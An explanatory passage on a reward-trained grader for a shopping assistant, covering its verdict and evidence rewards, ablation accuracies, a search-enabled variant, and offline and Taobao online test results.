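R_verdict rewards the right choice. For R_evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol checks the factual claims in each assessment against the evidence available to the grader. It scores them 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and R_evidence is the average score. Suppose a correct choice gets 1, R_evidence has a weight of 0.25, and the grader compares two rucksacks on three criteria. If the evidence fully supports four of the six assessments and partly supports one, R_evidence is 0.75 and the total reward is 1.19. A wrong choice with full support would get only 0.25, less than the 1 for a correct choice with no support.

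In tests of a 9-billion-parameter version on 373 expert-labelled choices, this stage gave 73.2% accuracy. Without the evidence reward, accuracy was 70.2%, a difference of 11 choices that could be due to chance. Without the verdict reward, it was only 54.2%, so rewarding accurate citations alone evidently doesn't teach a grader which facts matter to the shopper.

A further stage used 747 examples, including 135 hard pairs in which both responses met the shopper's stated requirements and the choice depended on personal preferences. After this stage, a 27-billion-parameter version reached 82.6%. A scalar model trained from the same starting model on the same preferences reached 66.2%, even though the generative grader had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that could search product information and reviews when a decisive fact was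 missing. It searched in 22% of cases and reached 87.4%. Search lets a grader check facts that it can't get from memory or better reasoning, such as a product's current stock.

The shopping assistant's overall score in an offline evaluation also rose, from 0.653 to 0.728 after GRPO with this grader, compared with 0.715 after GRPO with a Gemini judge calibrated to experts. In a 14-day online test on Taobao, training with the grader raised the rate of effective shopping assistance by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33 points. A test with real shoppers is rare in this literature and avoids grading the policy with a model related to its own grader. But satisfaction doesn't measure groundedness, because a shopper can be pleased with a product description that is wrong. The gains also reflect the shopping data and every stage of training, so they can't be attributed to the evidence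 reward in particular.
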